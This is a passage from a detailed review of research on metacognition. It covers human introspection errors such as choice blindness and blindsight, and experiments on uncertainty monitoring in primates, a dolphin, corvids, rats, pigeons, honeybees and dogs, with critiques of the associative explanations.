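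The relationship may even be slightly negative for learning ability. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 43 experiments in which 2,406 people studied material, predicted which items they would remember and then tried to recall them. People who recalled more were slightly worse at predicting which items they would recall (r = −0.10), apparently because good learners often remembered items they had expected to forget, while poor learners forgot them as predicted. The analysis excluded multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses make poor learners look like worse judges of their own memory than they are. It measured ability by the number of items recalled, so it provides no direct evidence about IQ.

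### Does self-knowledge carry over between tasks?

If self-monitoring is one general ability, someone who is good at judging their eyesight should also be good at judging their memory. Most early studies found no such correlation, but they typically had between 23 and 52 participants, too few to detect a moderate one reliably. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues, 2020) tested 181 young adults on four tasks: remembering word pairs, answering general-knowledge questions, comparing groups of dots, and reading a string such as 7A5N2, adding up its numbers and keeping track of its letters. After each answer, participants rated their confidence.

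Metacognitive efficiency correlated between tasks in five of the six possible pairs, including some in which task performance did not correlate. This is good evidence that self-monitoring is partly general. However, each task had only 40 trials, and the researchers dropped their preregistered measure because it did not correct for task skill. Their reason was sound, but choosing an analysis later leaves more room for a chance result. *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* also found a moderate correlation (0.37) between metacognitive ability in a memory task and in a learning task. That ability did not correlate with performance in either task.

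Some self-monitoring ability is specific to the task. Mazancieux and colleagues cite evidence that damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, can impair people's judgments of their own perception while sparing their judgments of their own memory. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* concludes that the correlation between people's self-monitoring accuracy on different tasks depends on which kinds of task researchers compare. People may still have something like a g factor for self-monitoring, but Double's result suggests that it differs from the g that intelligence tests measure.

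### When children begin to ask for help

Children can act on their uncertainty long before they can explain it. *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* (Beran, Decker and colleagues, 2012) adapted a test designed for animals. The children, who were about four and a half on average, had to give blue presents to a boy mouse and pink ones to a girl mouse. The presents came in 20 shades from pure blue to pure pink, so those in the middle were hard to classify. A child who was unsure could give the present to a helper, who passed it to the right mouse. The children got a sticker after every five presents whatever they did, so asking for help earned them nothing extra.

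The children asked for help most often on the middle shades, where they also made the most mistakes. Of the 17 children in the analysis, 15 used the helper on at least 10% of trials. But they spread their requests over about the middle third of the colors, less precisely than adults and monkeys usually do in similar tests. Wrong answers produced a sad face and a beep, so a child could also have learned by association to send purplish presents to the helper, without monitoring any uncertainty.

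That explanation fits less well with an earlier memory test that Beran and colleagues describe. Children aged three and a half memorized pairs of items and could then skip questions about them. When the experimenters later asked about every pair, the children did better on those they had chosen to answer than on those they had skipped. A child can't do this just by learning that one color is troublesome, though some pairs may have been recognizably harder than others. Children take longer to learn to talk about what they know. By about five, they report more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, and third-graders predict their own memory better than first-graders. General capability rises over the same years, but so do vocabulary, schooling and practice at answering adults' questions, so we can't conclude from these improvements that capability is responsible.

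### Explaining one's own choices

Adults have the general capability that young children lack, but they are often wrong about why they did something. The classic evidence comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it directly, almost all denied that it had mattered.

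In another experiment, people memorized word pairs and then named a detergent. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide. But they tended to explain their choice by saying that Tide was a well-known brand or that their mother used it, which are plausible explanations that anyone could have come up with.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this point directly. Participants read about a job applicant and rated her on several qualities, while the experimenters varied details such as whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. For most qualities, participants' accounts of how these details had influenced them bore little relation to the real effects but closely matched the guesses of people who had never rated her. Participants accurately described what influenced their ratings of her intelligence, but so did the people who hadn't rated her. Participants seemed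 to be applying a shared theory of what influences judgment rather than using privileged access to their own thinking. Language models can make a similar mistake when they describe how they did a sum.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time on about 13% of these trials, and on no more than 26% even when counting swaps they only later said they had noticed. When they didn't notice, they often justified a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising features that only the rejected face had. Researchers call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness".

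Choice blindness shows that people can invent reasons without realizing it. It does not show that they had no access to their real reasons when they chose, because they may have known them and then forgotten. These experiments also did not compare people of different intelligence. They do count against the idea that an agent can automatically report any information it uses, since position affected the shoppers' choices and the shoppers could not say so.

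### Blindsight

People with blindsight can respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. The condition can follow damage to the primary visual cortex, where most information from the eyes first reaches the cortex. In the 1970s, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues studied a man known as D.B., who reported seeing nothing in part of his visual field after surgery. When they persuaded him to guess, he could accurately point to lights there and tell an X from an O, and he was astonished to learn how well he had done.

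In 2007, Navindra Persaud and colleagues asked another patient, G.Y., to bet on his answers. He answered correctly about 70% of the time in his blind field, but placed the higher bet on only about half of his correct answers. He would have won more by betting high every time. Visual information seems to have guided his answers without making him correspondingly confident in them.

Reluctance to bet can also reflect caution. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that people with blindsight have weak, degraded conscious vision that they hesitate to call seeing. If he is right, part of the problem is metacognitive bias, and their reports understate what they experience. Blindsight is still a striking example of people performing better than their own reports suggest, but it is weaker evidence that they have no awareness at all.

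### Reporting current experience

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and feeling at the moment, and usually know more about their own emotions and plans than an observer does. People can still be wrong about what caused a feeling, as when someone with a headache wrongly blames the wine.

In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can give useful reports when they say what is passing through their attention as they work, for example by muttering "carry the one" during a sum. Reports become less reliable when an experimenter later asks for causes that the person may never have attended to. In Russell Hurlburt's experience-sampling studies, a beeper sounds at random moments and participants note what they were experiencing just before it. This leaves them less time to forget or theorize, though nobody can check most of their descriptions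 against an independent record.

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues returned to choice blindness in 2013. Before showing the switched photograph, they interviewed some participants in detail about how they had made their choice, steering them away from general explanations and back to the moment of choosing. Participants then detected about 80% of the switches, compared with about a third without the interview. The interview may have given people access to reasons they would otherwise have missed. But it also made them spend longer recalling the face they had chosen, which would help them notice a switch even if their account of their reasons was wrong.

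## Uncertainty monitoring in monkeys and apes

The test in which young children could hand a purplish present to a helper came from research on animals. A monkey can't say that it is unsure, so researchers must infer its doubt from its behavior. In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), Hampton lists what such a test needs: a main task with right and wrong answers, some variation in how well the animal does, a second behavior such as skipping questions, and evidence that this behavior is correlated with how well the animal does. An animal that often skips questions but does so at random fails the test because its skipping is unrelated to its performance.

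### Skipping hard questions

J. David Smith and colleagues first tested a dolphin, then in 1997 gave a visual test to rhesus monkeys, the macaques that most laboratories use for this research. A monkey saw a box of lit dots on a screen and used a joystick to classify it as "dense" if it held exactly 2,950 dots or "sparse" if it held fewer. The monkey got food for a right answer and a time-out for a wrong one. It could also pick a third symbol, which replaced the question with an easy one.

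The monkeys mostly picked the third symbol, which skipped the trial, when the number of dots was close to the dividing line, where they also made the most mistakes. People given the same task did much the same, and said they skipped when they felt unsure. But a monkey could also have learned to skip boxes with slightly fewer than 2,950 dots because they rarely lead to food.

In 1998, Smith's group made this harder to learn by testing memory. Two monkeys, Abel and Baker, saw four polygons one at a time, then a single polygon, and could either indicate whether it had been on the list or skip the question. Monkeys, like people, remember the first and last items on a list better than the middle ones, and Abel and Baker skipped more often when the polygon came from the middle of the list than from either end. The program assigned 101 polygons to positions at random, so the monkeys could not tell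 from a polygon's appearance where in the list it had been. But both monkeys skipped most often when the polygon had not been on the list. This made sense for Abel, who did poorly on those questions, but Baker was good at them. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow on them, since he might have learned to skip whenever he was slow.

### Deciding before the test appears

In Hampton's 2001 experiment, two rhesus monkeys had to decide, before seeing a memory test, whether to take it. A monkey looked at a picture, waited, and later had to find that picture among four. Hampton lengthened the wait until each monkey was making a fair number of mistakes. At the end of the wait, the monkey could usually choose to take the test, which earned a favorite food if it answered correctly, or skip it for a guaranteed but less attractive food. On the remaining trials, it had to take the test.

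The forced trials show how well the monkey does when it can't skip. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture 60% of the time and otherwise guesses, with a ¼ chance of being right. It will get 60% + (40% × ¼) = 70% of forced trials right. On the trials it chooses to take, it will also get 70% right if it skips at random, but it will get all of them right if it skips whenever it has forgotten.

Hampton's monkeys did better on tests they chose to take than on forced ones, and they skipped more tests after longer waits. When Hampton left out the first picture on some trials, so that there was nothing to remember, the monkeys skipped the great majority of tests. This result is the best single piece of evidence that monkeys monitor their memory, because they could not have been reacting to the test pictures or to their own hesitation over them. Hampton still draws the conclusion tentatively. A monkey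 might, for instance, tell from its posture whether it has been paying attention. That would explain the trials without a picture only if seeing a picture is what makes the monkey attentive.

### Betting on an answer

Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had two rhesus monkeys bet on their answers after giving them. In the memory version, described in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a monkey saw six pictures, then nine at once, and had to touch the one it had seen before. It then chose between a high-confidence symbol, which earned a large reward only if the answer was right, and a low-confidence symbol, which earned a small reward either way. Before getting any feedback, the monkeys bet high more often after right answers than after wrong ones. They had already learned to bet on perceptual judgments, and they carried that skill over to the memory task.

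However, slow answers were more often wrong, and the monkeys tended to bet low after them. A monkey that bet low whenever it had been slow could do well on both tasks. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports a later experiment in which four macaques showed their confidence by how long they would wait for a possible reward. Their metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′) was above zero in both a memory task and a visual one. This shows that their confidence tracked their accuracy to some extent, but not that their efficiency was near the ideal value of 1. According to Subias and colleagues, these monkeys relied on their response times only when the experimenters disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex, so slowness probably did not normally guide them.

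### Looking before choosing

Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter's 2001 test requires much less training. An experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in full view of the animal and sometimes behind a screen. The animal may take the contents of only one tube, but it can first bend down and look through the tubes. The animal passes if it looks more often when it did not see the experimenter hide the food.

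Chimpanzees, orangutans and young children all did this. But three of the six chimpanzees and one of the three orangutans also looked often when they had no need to. Untrained rhesus monkeys passed a later version, a field experiment by Alexandra Rosati and Laurie Santos in which each monkey had one trial with two tubes arranged in a V. Monkeys that had not seen the food being hidden tended to walk to the point of the V, where they could look into both tubes, while the others tended to go straight to the food.

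An animal could pass by following a simple rule: go to food if you have seen where it is, and otherwise search until you find it. Call therefore shook the tube so that the apes could hear the food rattle. Those that could use the sound to locate the food then looked less, although they had not seen it. When looking took more effort, apes made fewer unnecessary looks but kept making the necessary ones. Apes search for tools as well as food, peeking over a barrier to find out which tool is where.

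Tomasello adds that apes who found one tube empty chose the other without checking it. But Subias and colleagues report that apes rarely reason by elimination in this way, especially when there are more tubes. They suggest that combining inference with self-monitoring may be too demanding.

### Could the animals simply have learned what pays?

According to the associative account, animals skip because of the rewards that followed similar choices in the past. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to a monkey, a time-out for a wrong answer is worth −1, and skipping is worth 0.2. If the monkey's chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, which is better than skipping only if p is above 0.6. A learner that remembers the average reward for each action at each number of dots will therefore learn to skip the hard boxes without needing any information about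 its own uncertainty.

Smith's group tried to block this kind of learning by withholding feedback until the monkey had finished several trials, then delivering all the rewards and time-outs together. The monkey could no longer tell which answer had earned which result, but it still skipped hard questions. In 2012, Mike Le Pelley showed that a simulated learner with no metacognition could produce the same pattern under delayed feedback. The delay makes learning harder, but a group of trials with more right answers still ends with more reward, so a learner can gradually find out which choices lead to reward. Skipping hard questions under delayed feedback is therefore weaker evidence of metacognition than it first seemed.

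New tasks are a tougher test for the associative account, because an animal has no history of rewards with pictures it has never seen. Rhesus monkeys have transferred skipping to new tasks, and they have carried betting over from visual tasks to memory tasks. In another experiment, a single monkey still skipped appropriately when researchers disrupted its memory with magnetic pulses.

A different explanation, response competition, involves no learning about which questions are hard. An animal that knows the answer reaches for it at once, while one that doesn't know has no strong urge to do anything and may drift toward skipping or looking. Hampton assessed which explanations each experiment leaves open:

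| Test | Learned from how the task looks | Learned from the animal's own hesitation | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense or sparse boxes | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Lists of polygons | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Choosing before a memory test | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Betting after an answer | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Food in tubes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |

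Later experiments have weakened the case for response competition in the tubes task. On that account, an animal looks only because it has no strong urge to choose, so better food should make it choose sooner and look less. Apes instead looked more when the food was better, and Japanese macaques did not look less. But looking at good food may be pleasant in itself, which would hide the effect.

Monkeys' errors in judging their own memory are also informative. When Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues varied the contrast of the pictures in a memory test, rhesus monkeys' confidence changed although their accuracy did not. People make similar mistakes, probably because they take seeing something easily as a sign that they know it. A monkey that had only learned which pictures brought the most reward in the experiment would have had no reason to treat high- and low-contrast pictures differently, though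 it might have learned elsewhere that clear things are easier to recognize.

Subias and colleagues report a consensus that simple associative learning can't explain all the results, but association may still play a part. Hampton points out that an animal could learn to respond to a weak memory in the same way that it learns to respond to a light. A monkey that learns by association to skip when its memory is weak is also monitoring its memory.

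### Uncertain, or aware of being uncertain?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that these animals are uncertain but denies that they must represent their uncertainty. On his account, a monkey facing a difficult box has a weak belief that the box is dense and another that it is sparse. It wants food and dislikes time-outs, so both answers look risky and make it anxious, and the third symbol looks better. Similarly, someone who turns back from a frozen pond may be thinking only about the ice, not about their beliefs about it. Carruthers explains looking into tubes in much the same way, saying that ignorance makes the animals curious.

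Experiments provide some evidence against the view that a monkey's confidence is nothing more than the strength of its belief or memory. If it were, anything that impaired the monkey's confidence judgments should also impair its answers. When researchers temporarily shut down particular areas of the frontal cortex, monkeys became worse at judging their memories but remembered just as well. Giving monkeys a second mental task can also disrupt their confidence judgments without making their answers less accurate. Monkeys therefore seem to have a separate process that assesses how well their memory or perception is working.

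Carruthers can reply that this process may produce only a feeling of risk or anxiety, without a thought such as "I have forgotten". As Perner pointed out, behavior alone can hardly rule this out.

Joëlle Proust, also a philosopher, takes a position in between, arguing that animals can have procedural metacognition, in which feelings of knowing or of uncertainty guide their behavior. Allritz, McEwen and Call (2021), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*, describe it as following rules of thumb, such as seeking more information when something is hard to remember. An animal can follow such a rule without having a concept of memory or knowledge, and without being able to think about the rule. People do something similar when they keep trying to recall a name that is on the tip of their tongue, without first forming a theory about their memory.

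Proust and Carruthers agree that a monkey can skip a question without any concept of its own mind, but they disagree about whether the feeling that prompts it to skip counts as metacognition. An animal is monitoring its uncertainty in the functional sense if the feeling depends on how well its own thinking is going and the animal uses it to decide what to do next. The brain experiments favor this description, but they do not show that monkeys have the second-order representations Carruthers requires.

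Allritz and colleagues looked for outward signs of uncertainty. They taught three chimpanzees to touch five pictures in a fixed order, then showed them two of the pictures at a time. All three chimpanzees' hands wavered more between the pictures on harder pairs, though the animals nearly always chose correctly. Hampton would not count wavering as privileged access, since an observer could see it too. Allritz and colleagues reply that people also use their own behavior to judge how sure they are. Across 76 datasets from 4,089 people, those who took longer to answer were less confident (r = −0.24 on average). Allritz and colleagues see no good reason to deny that an ape would be showing metacognition if it used its wavering to decide when to skip a question. Their experiment could not show whether chimpanzees do this, because it gave them no option to skip.

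### Do more capable primates do better?

Uncertainty monitoring appears to improve with general capability among primates, though the trend is less clear between apes and macaques, and the tests are hard to compare. Great apes and macaques usually pass the tests, capuchin monkeys have mixed results, and three species of lemur showed no sign of monitoring in the tubes task.

Apes seem more flexible than monkeys when they look for information. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* found that, unlike apes, the macaques as a group did not adjust their looking to both the effort involved and the value of the food. Only one macaque did. Apes can also reconsider a choice. Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues let apes choose the larger of two rewards, then turned the boxes so that lenses made the other reward look larger. The apes tended to look again from above before making a final choice, as five-year-old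 children did but three-year-olds did not.

However, the evidence is stronger for macaques than for apes on the memory test that animals must decide in advance whether to take. Orangutans and gorillas could look for two grapes under one of several cups or take a single grape from a cup that always had one. They tended to take the single grape when they lacked information about the others. But when they had to decide before the memory test, only one animal in each of the two experiments skipped it appropriately. Macaques usually get long computerized training, while apes get few trials and little training, so the comparison is weak evidence about which group monitors itself better.

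Tufted capuchins, from South America, are the more interesting case because they have large brains for their size and some wild capuchins use stone tools. Michael Beran and colleagues asked capuchins to classify boxes of dots as sparse or dense. The monkeys used a third, "intermediate" response well, but when an "uncertain" response replaced it, they hardly used the new response, even when mistakes brought a penalty. Subias and colleagues take this as evidence that "uncertain" is not just another category for macaques, who do use it. The inference is a little shaky because capuchins had more reason to choose "intermediate", which earned food when correct, than "uncertain", which never did.

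Capuchins are also unusually willing to take risks, and guessing between two answers is right half the time. When Beran's group changed the rewards, capuchins skipped more of the questions they were likely to get wrong, though still not many. They also did better when they did not have to give up the chance to answer. In one experiment, a monkey answered a memory question and then, before learning whether it was right, had to walk to another place to collect any reward. The capuchins' movements reflected their accuracy to some extent, but less precisely than chimpanzees' did in a similar test.

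Capuchins' performance with tubes is also uneven. They have looked into transparent tubes, where they could already see the food, and into bent tubes, where looking could not help. When looking became harder, they looked less, whether or not they knew where the food was. In one study of five capuchins, Subias and colleagues credit three with looking less when they had seen the food being hidden, while Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025), in *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, credit only one and add that earlier training may have taught those monkeys always to search.

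Jordan and colleagues then asked whether capuchins know *what* information they are missing. They gave 16 monkeys a choice of four cups, only one of which both contained food and had no lid. When covers hid the cups, a monkey could stand up to see which had lids, or crouch and look through the transparent stand to see which held food. The monkeys peeked more when the cups were hidden, which suggests that they noticed they lacked information. But whether they needed to find the food or the open cup did not affect where they looked. With the cups hidden, they chose correctly 36% of the time, compared with 68% when they could see the cups and 25% by chance. Peeking in the right place did not noticeably help (38% correct, against 34% otherwise).

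These results fit a simple form of procedural metacognition, in which a monkey feels that something is missing without knowing what. They do not show that capuchins are worse at this than macaques or apes, because Jordan and colleagues tested no other species on the task. The monkeys may also have found it hard to use two kinds of peek in five seconds.

Whether capuchins are an exception to the trend depends on how we estimate capability. A capuchin's brain weighs about 70 grams, a rhesus monkey's about 90, and a chimpanzee's nearly 400, but relative to body size the capuchin's is larger than the rhesus monkey's. In MacLean and colleagues' comparison of species, absolute brain size predicted self-control better than relative brain size did. The capuchins' weaker results are what we would expect from their absolute brain size, but they are surprising given their relative brain size or tool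 use.

Ancestry could also explain the pattern. Apes and macaques are more closely related to each other than either is to capuchins, the only American monkeys researchers had tested by the time of Subias and colleagues' 2024 review. The review lists only about a dozen of the more than 500 primate species, and most of the evidence on monkeys comes from rhesus macaques. Its success ratings also partly reflect how much researchers have studied each species. For example, it rates bonobos lower than chimpanzees, apparently because it lists only the tubes test for them, though Tomasello describes other tests they have taken.

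Testing spider monkeys and gibbons, neither of which appears in the review, would help separate the effects of brain size from those of ancestry. Spider monkeys are American monkeys, like capuchins, but have somewhat larger brains than rhesus macaques. Gibbons are apes, but their brains are far smaller than a chimpanzee's. If capability matters more than ancestry, spider monkeys should do about as well as macaques, and gibbons should do worse than the great apes.

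## Uncertainty monitoring in corvids, cetaceans and smaller-brained animals

To find out whether uncertainty monitoring has evolved more than once, researchers have to test animals other than primates, because several primate species may have inherited it from one ancestor. These other animals' brains also vary far more than primPrimates' do. A dolphin's brain is larger than any nonhuman primate's, a raven's is much smaller than a capuchin's, and a honeybee's has only about a million neurons.

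### One dolphin

The study that opened this field tested a bottlenose dolphin called Natua. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) describes the experiment, which Smith and other colleagues published in 1995. Natua heard a tone and pressed one paddle for "high" or another for "low". The tone was exactly 2,100 Hz (high) on half the trials and between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz (low) on the rest. Correct answers earned food. A third paddle ended the trial and played a low tone so easy that he always got it right.

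Natua's answers switched from mostly "low" to mostly "high" at about 2,080 Hz. He used the third paddle most at about 2,085 Hz, a small fraction of a semitone below the high tone, and people given a similar task did much the same. He also sometimes swam slowly, waggled his head or worked his jaw before answering. Observers who did not know the pitch of the tones rated this hesitation, which rose and fell with pitch in the same way as his use of the third paddle.

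The blind ratings were a good control, but the experiment did little to rule out the associative account. Tones near 2,085 Hz often led to mistakes and the third paddle led to an easy reward, so Natua could have learned to avoid those tones. He could decline any trial, and the experiment lacked the mix of free and forced trials that Hampton later used with monkeys.

Smith and colleagues reply that no dolphin could hear 2,085 Hz as a third kind of tone between high and low, especially with a minute between trials. They think Natua was responding to his uncertainty about which tone he had heard. But the associative models work without a third kind of tone, as long as both answers have been poorly rewarded near the threshold. Smith and colleagues object that such a model would fit a consciously unsure person just as well. That is true, but it means that the pattern of declining can't show which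 explanation is right. The hesitation can't either, since two equally strong urges would also make an animal waver.

The bigger problem is that all the experimental evidence on uncertainty monitoring in dolphins and whales seems to come from one dolphin, Natua, and has apparently not been replicated. *Uncertainty monitoring and information seeking in non-primate animals* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies up to October 2020 and lists no other cetacean study. Itleaves Natua out of its pooled analysis because he was a sample of one. Bauer, Cook and Harley (2020), in *The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals*, note that laboratory experiments with marine mammals often have only one or two subjects. The method is also laborious. According to *Inaugurating the Study of Animal Metacognition*, finding Natua's threshold required a great many trials and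 training in a special response.

Even so, *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* (Marino, Connor and colleagues, 2007) lists awareness of their own knowledge among dolphins' abilities, and cites only this experiment as evidence. Natua's results show that a dolphin can pass such a test, but results from one animal can't show how many dolphins would pass or how dolphins compare with apes.

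### Jays, crows and ravens

Corvids, the crow family, have been studied more. In *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025) had each jay watch an experimenter hide its favorite food under one of two red cups and then shuffle the cups. The cups moved once on easy trials and three or four times on hard trials. The jay could then lift either one of the red cups or a blue cup that always held its second-favorite food. Nine birds started, but two lost interest. The other seven had 88 trials each, half of them hard.

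Three birds, Dolci, Jaylo and Poe, skipped between 71 and 75% of the hard trials and far fewer of the easy ones. When they chose a red cup on a hard trial, they were right at least 80% of the time, against 50% by chance. Loconsole and colleagues count these three as monitoring their uncertainty. The other four skipped fewer than half of the hard trials, and none reliably beat chance on the rest.

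Skipping more than half is an arbitrary pass mark, though. Chinook, one of the four, skipped 43% of hard trials and only 7% of easy ones, which is quite selective. Only Godot skipped both kinds at nearly the same rate. A bird that has lost track of the food may also have good reason to guess, since guessing wins its favorite food half the time. Guessing is the better choice if the bird values its second favorite less than half as much. Loconsole and colleagues suggest that boldness, impulsiveness and food eaten outside the experiment could also explain the differences between birds.

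The blue cup was available on every test trial, so this study had no forced trials either. Loconsole and colleagues argue that a bird that skipped only because the cups had moved a lot would have done no better than chance on the hard trials it took. But Dolci, Jaylo and Poe may have been better at following cups, in which case they would have done well on forced trials too. Their accuracy also comes from very few trials, with Dolci right on 10 out of 12 and Jaylo on 9 out of 11.

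The jays made their choice with all the cups in front of them, so a bird with no strong urge to lift either red cup might have chosen the blue one by default. It is harder to decide whether to take a test before it appears. Lambert and Osvath (2020), in *Investigating information seeking in ravens (Corvus corax)*, describe a 2012 memory experiment by Goto and Watanabe with three large-billed crows. After answering, but before learning the result, a crow could switch to an option with a lower chance of reward. The crows did this more often when they had answered wrongly, but they showed no such skill when they had to decide before the test. They therefore passed only the version that is easier to explain without self-monitoring, because a crow that has already answered can go by its own hesitation.

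Nicola Clayton's group at Cambridge has studied how western scrub-jays look for information. In a 2014 experiment, the jays could watch through peepholes as experimenters hid food in two compartments. They had to watch one compartment to learn where the food was, but could find the food in the other without watching. They spent longer watching the first. In 2016, Watanabe and Clayton gave scrub-jays a two-tube version of the tubes test. The birds looked into the tubes more often when they had not seen the food being hidden, had to wait before choosing, or had seen the experimenter move the food between the tubes.

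The last result is hard to explain if the jays were only following a simple search rule, since they had seen the final hiding place and still checked. However, remembering the food in two places might have slowed them down and given them time to look, even if they were not monitoring their memory.

Lambert and Osvath gave the tubes test to five hand-raised ravens, with three tubes and 96 trials per bird. The ravens chose a tube by pecking a button above it, which let the researchers distinguish choosing from looking. The ravens looked into at least one tube on 98% of the trials when they had not seen the food being hidden, and on 93% when they had. By the usual standard, they failed the test. They did look more times when they had not seen the food hidden (an average of 2.2 times per trial, against 1.5), but a raven that searches until it finds food would do this too. It would need one look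 if it started where it last saw the food, and an average of two if it started at random.

The ravens still checked when they had seen the food go in, which is odd because their first look was usually into the correct tube. Lambert and Osvath point out that looking took little effort. Ravens also steal one another's hidden food and sometimes only pretend to hide it, so a raven has reason to doubt what it has seen, even if its memory is good. The researchers suggest making ravens open a door before looking, which might prevent unnecessary checks.

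### Rats, pigeons and honeybees

Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal's 2007 study of three rats included forced trials, which the dolphin and jay studies lacked. The rats judged whether a burst of noise was short or long. They could decline some trials but had to take others. They declined more often when the length was hard to classify, and did better on trials they chose to take than on forced trials. But according to Smith and colleagues, Crystal and Foote concluded in 2009 that simple mechanisms were enough to explain the results of existing methods.

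Forced trials are most useful when they are compared with chosen trials of equal difficulty. A rat that has simply learned to avoid noises of medium length will skip many of them, but it will be no more accurate on those it chooses to take than on those it is forced to take. It can do better on the chosen trials only by responding to something that varies from trial to trial, such as how clearly it heard the noise, how attentive it was or how long it hesitated.

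Qu and colleagues pooled 11 papers that reported both how often animals declined and how much accuracy they gained on chosen trials. On average, the animals declined the hardest questions about 30 percentage points more often than the easiest, but they were only 6 points more accurate on chosen trials than on forced ones. The gain varied by species:

| Species | Papers | Animals | Accuracy gain (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
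|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 5 | 21 | 10.4 | 5.2 to 15.5 |
| Honeybee | 1 | 10 | 8.1 | −3.2 to 19.4 |
| Pigeon | 4 | 21 | 2.5 | −2.8 to 7.8 |
| Large-billed crow | 1 | 3 | 1.0 | −9.2 to 11.2 |

Only the rats' gain is clearly above zero. Pigeons skipped hard questions about as selectively as rats did but gained little or nothing, as we would expect if they had learned which questions earned little reward. But the intervals overlap, and Qu and colleagues found no reliable difference between the species. The crows' low figure comes from three birds and does not show that crows are worse than bees.

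As with rhesus monkeys, some studies also tested these animals on new material. In a 2011 study by Noriyuki Nakamura and colleagues, five of six pigeons and two of three bantam chickens carried their uncertainty responses over to new stimuli at least once, which is a lenient criterion. In a 2013 experiment by Clint Perry and Andrew Barron, four of ten honeybees transferred the behavior of declining trials to a new task. These are respectable results for animals with small brains.

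### How dogs went from failing to passing

For years, dogs seemed not to seek information when they needed it. In 2004, Juliane Bräuer and colleagues trained dogs to choose between two boxes by pressing a lever. Each box had a window on the far side with holes in it, so a dog could look or sniff before choosing. The dogs rarely did, and they checked no more often when they had not seen the food being hidden. In a 2010 study by McMahon and colleagues, dogs learned that food was always under the box with a white side. When the experimenters turned the boxes so that the white side no longer faced the dogs, none walked around to look for it.

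The same dogs did better when a person had the information. They could approach either a person who would point to the right box or one whose back was turned, and they chose the helpful person 65% of the time. They may have known they needed help, or learned that approaching people who point leads to food.

Belger and Bräuer (2018), in *Metacognition in dogs*, then ran a test without a lever. They hid food or a favorite toy behind one of two V-shaped fences, and a dog could look or sniff through a narrow gap at the corner, as dogs do anyway, before walking around to fetch it. To rule out checking by habit, they first made sure that each dog would go straight to a reward it had seen being hidden. This time dogs checked more often when they had not seen the hiding place, and also when the food was better, but no more often after a longer delay.

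A dog that searches whenever it can't locate the food would show much of the same pattern, so the experiment does not prove that dogs monitor their knowledge. It does show that the earlier failures had a lot to do with the test. Belger and Bräuer suspect that training had made pressing the lever automatic, so the dogs could not hold back long enough to look. Other failures also call for caution. The only arctic fox tested by 2020, in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, looked about as often when he had seen the food hidden as when he had not, and in a second experiment he did not look at all. But he was about 13 years old and had never taken part in an experiment.

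### A cheap ability or an easy test?

If honeybees can pass a test of uncertainty monitoring, either the ability needs very little brain or the test is too easy.

The ability may well require little extra machinery, because a brain that decides by weighing evidence already has much of what it needs for a rough sense of confidence. When the evidence for "long" barely outweighs the evidence for "short", the narrow margin suggests that the answer may be wrong. In 2008, Adam Kepecs and colleagues found signals of this kind in rats. The rats smelled a mixture of two odors and chose a side according to which was stronger, while the researchers recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead. After the choice but before any reward, many neurons fired at rates that reflected how likely the rat was to be right. The same mixture produced different firing after right and wrong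 choices, so the neurons were not just responding to how often that mixture led to a reward.

Rats also waited longer for a reward when they were more likely to have chosen correctly. In later work, disrupting this part of the brain interfered with that waiting pattern but left their choices as accurate as before. As in monkeys, judging an answer seems to be partly separate from producing it.

There is also good evidence that animals can pass some of the tests without monitoring their uncertainty. Pigeons can skip hard questions without becoming much more accurate on the ones they take, and ravens can look more often when they haven't seen the food just by searching until they find it. So both explanations are probably right, but for different animals. The accuracy gains and the recordings are fairly good evidence that rats monitor their uncertainty, while learning can mostly explain the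 pigeons' skipping. The bees' accuracy gain is too uncertain to tell which explanation fits them.

If a rough sense of confidence is this easy to produce, having one does not require high general capability. Capable animals might still need one, and would easily get it. Species might then differ in how flexibly they use it, for example by deciding before a test appears or by checking more when a mistake would matter more. Even then, it is not obvious how species would rank in flexibility. Dogs adjusted their checking to the value of the food, but wild Japanese macaques as a group did not in a comparable test.

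### Why these species can't yet settle the question

Qu and colleagues found no significant correlation between their animals' scores and brain weight, number of neurons or brain size relative to the body. But with one data point for each of four species, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could have missed even a strong relationship. Counting the animals separately doesn't solve this, because 21 rats still represent only one species.

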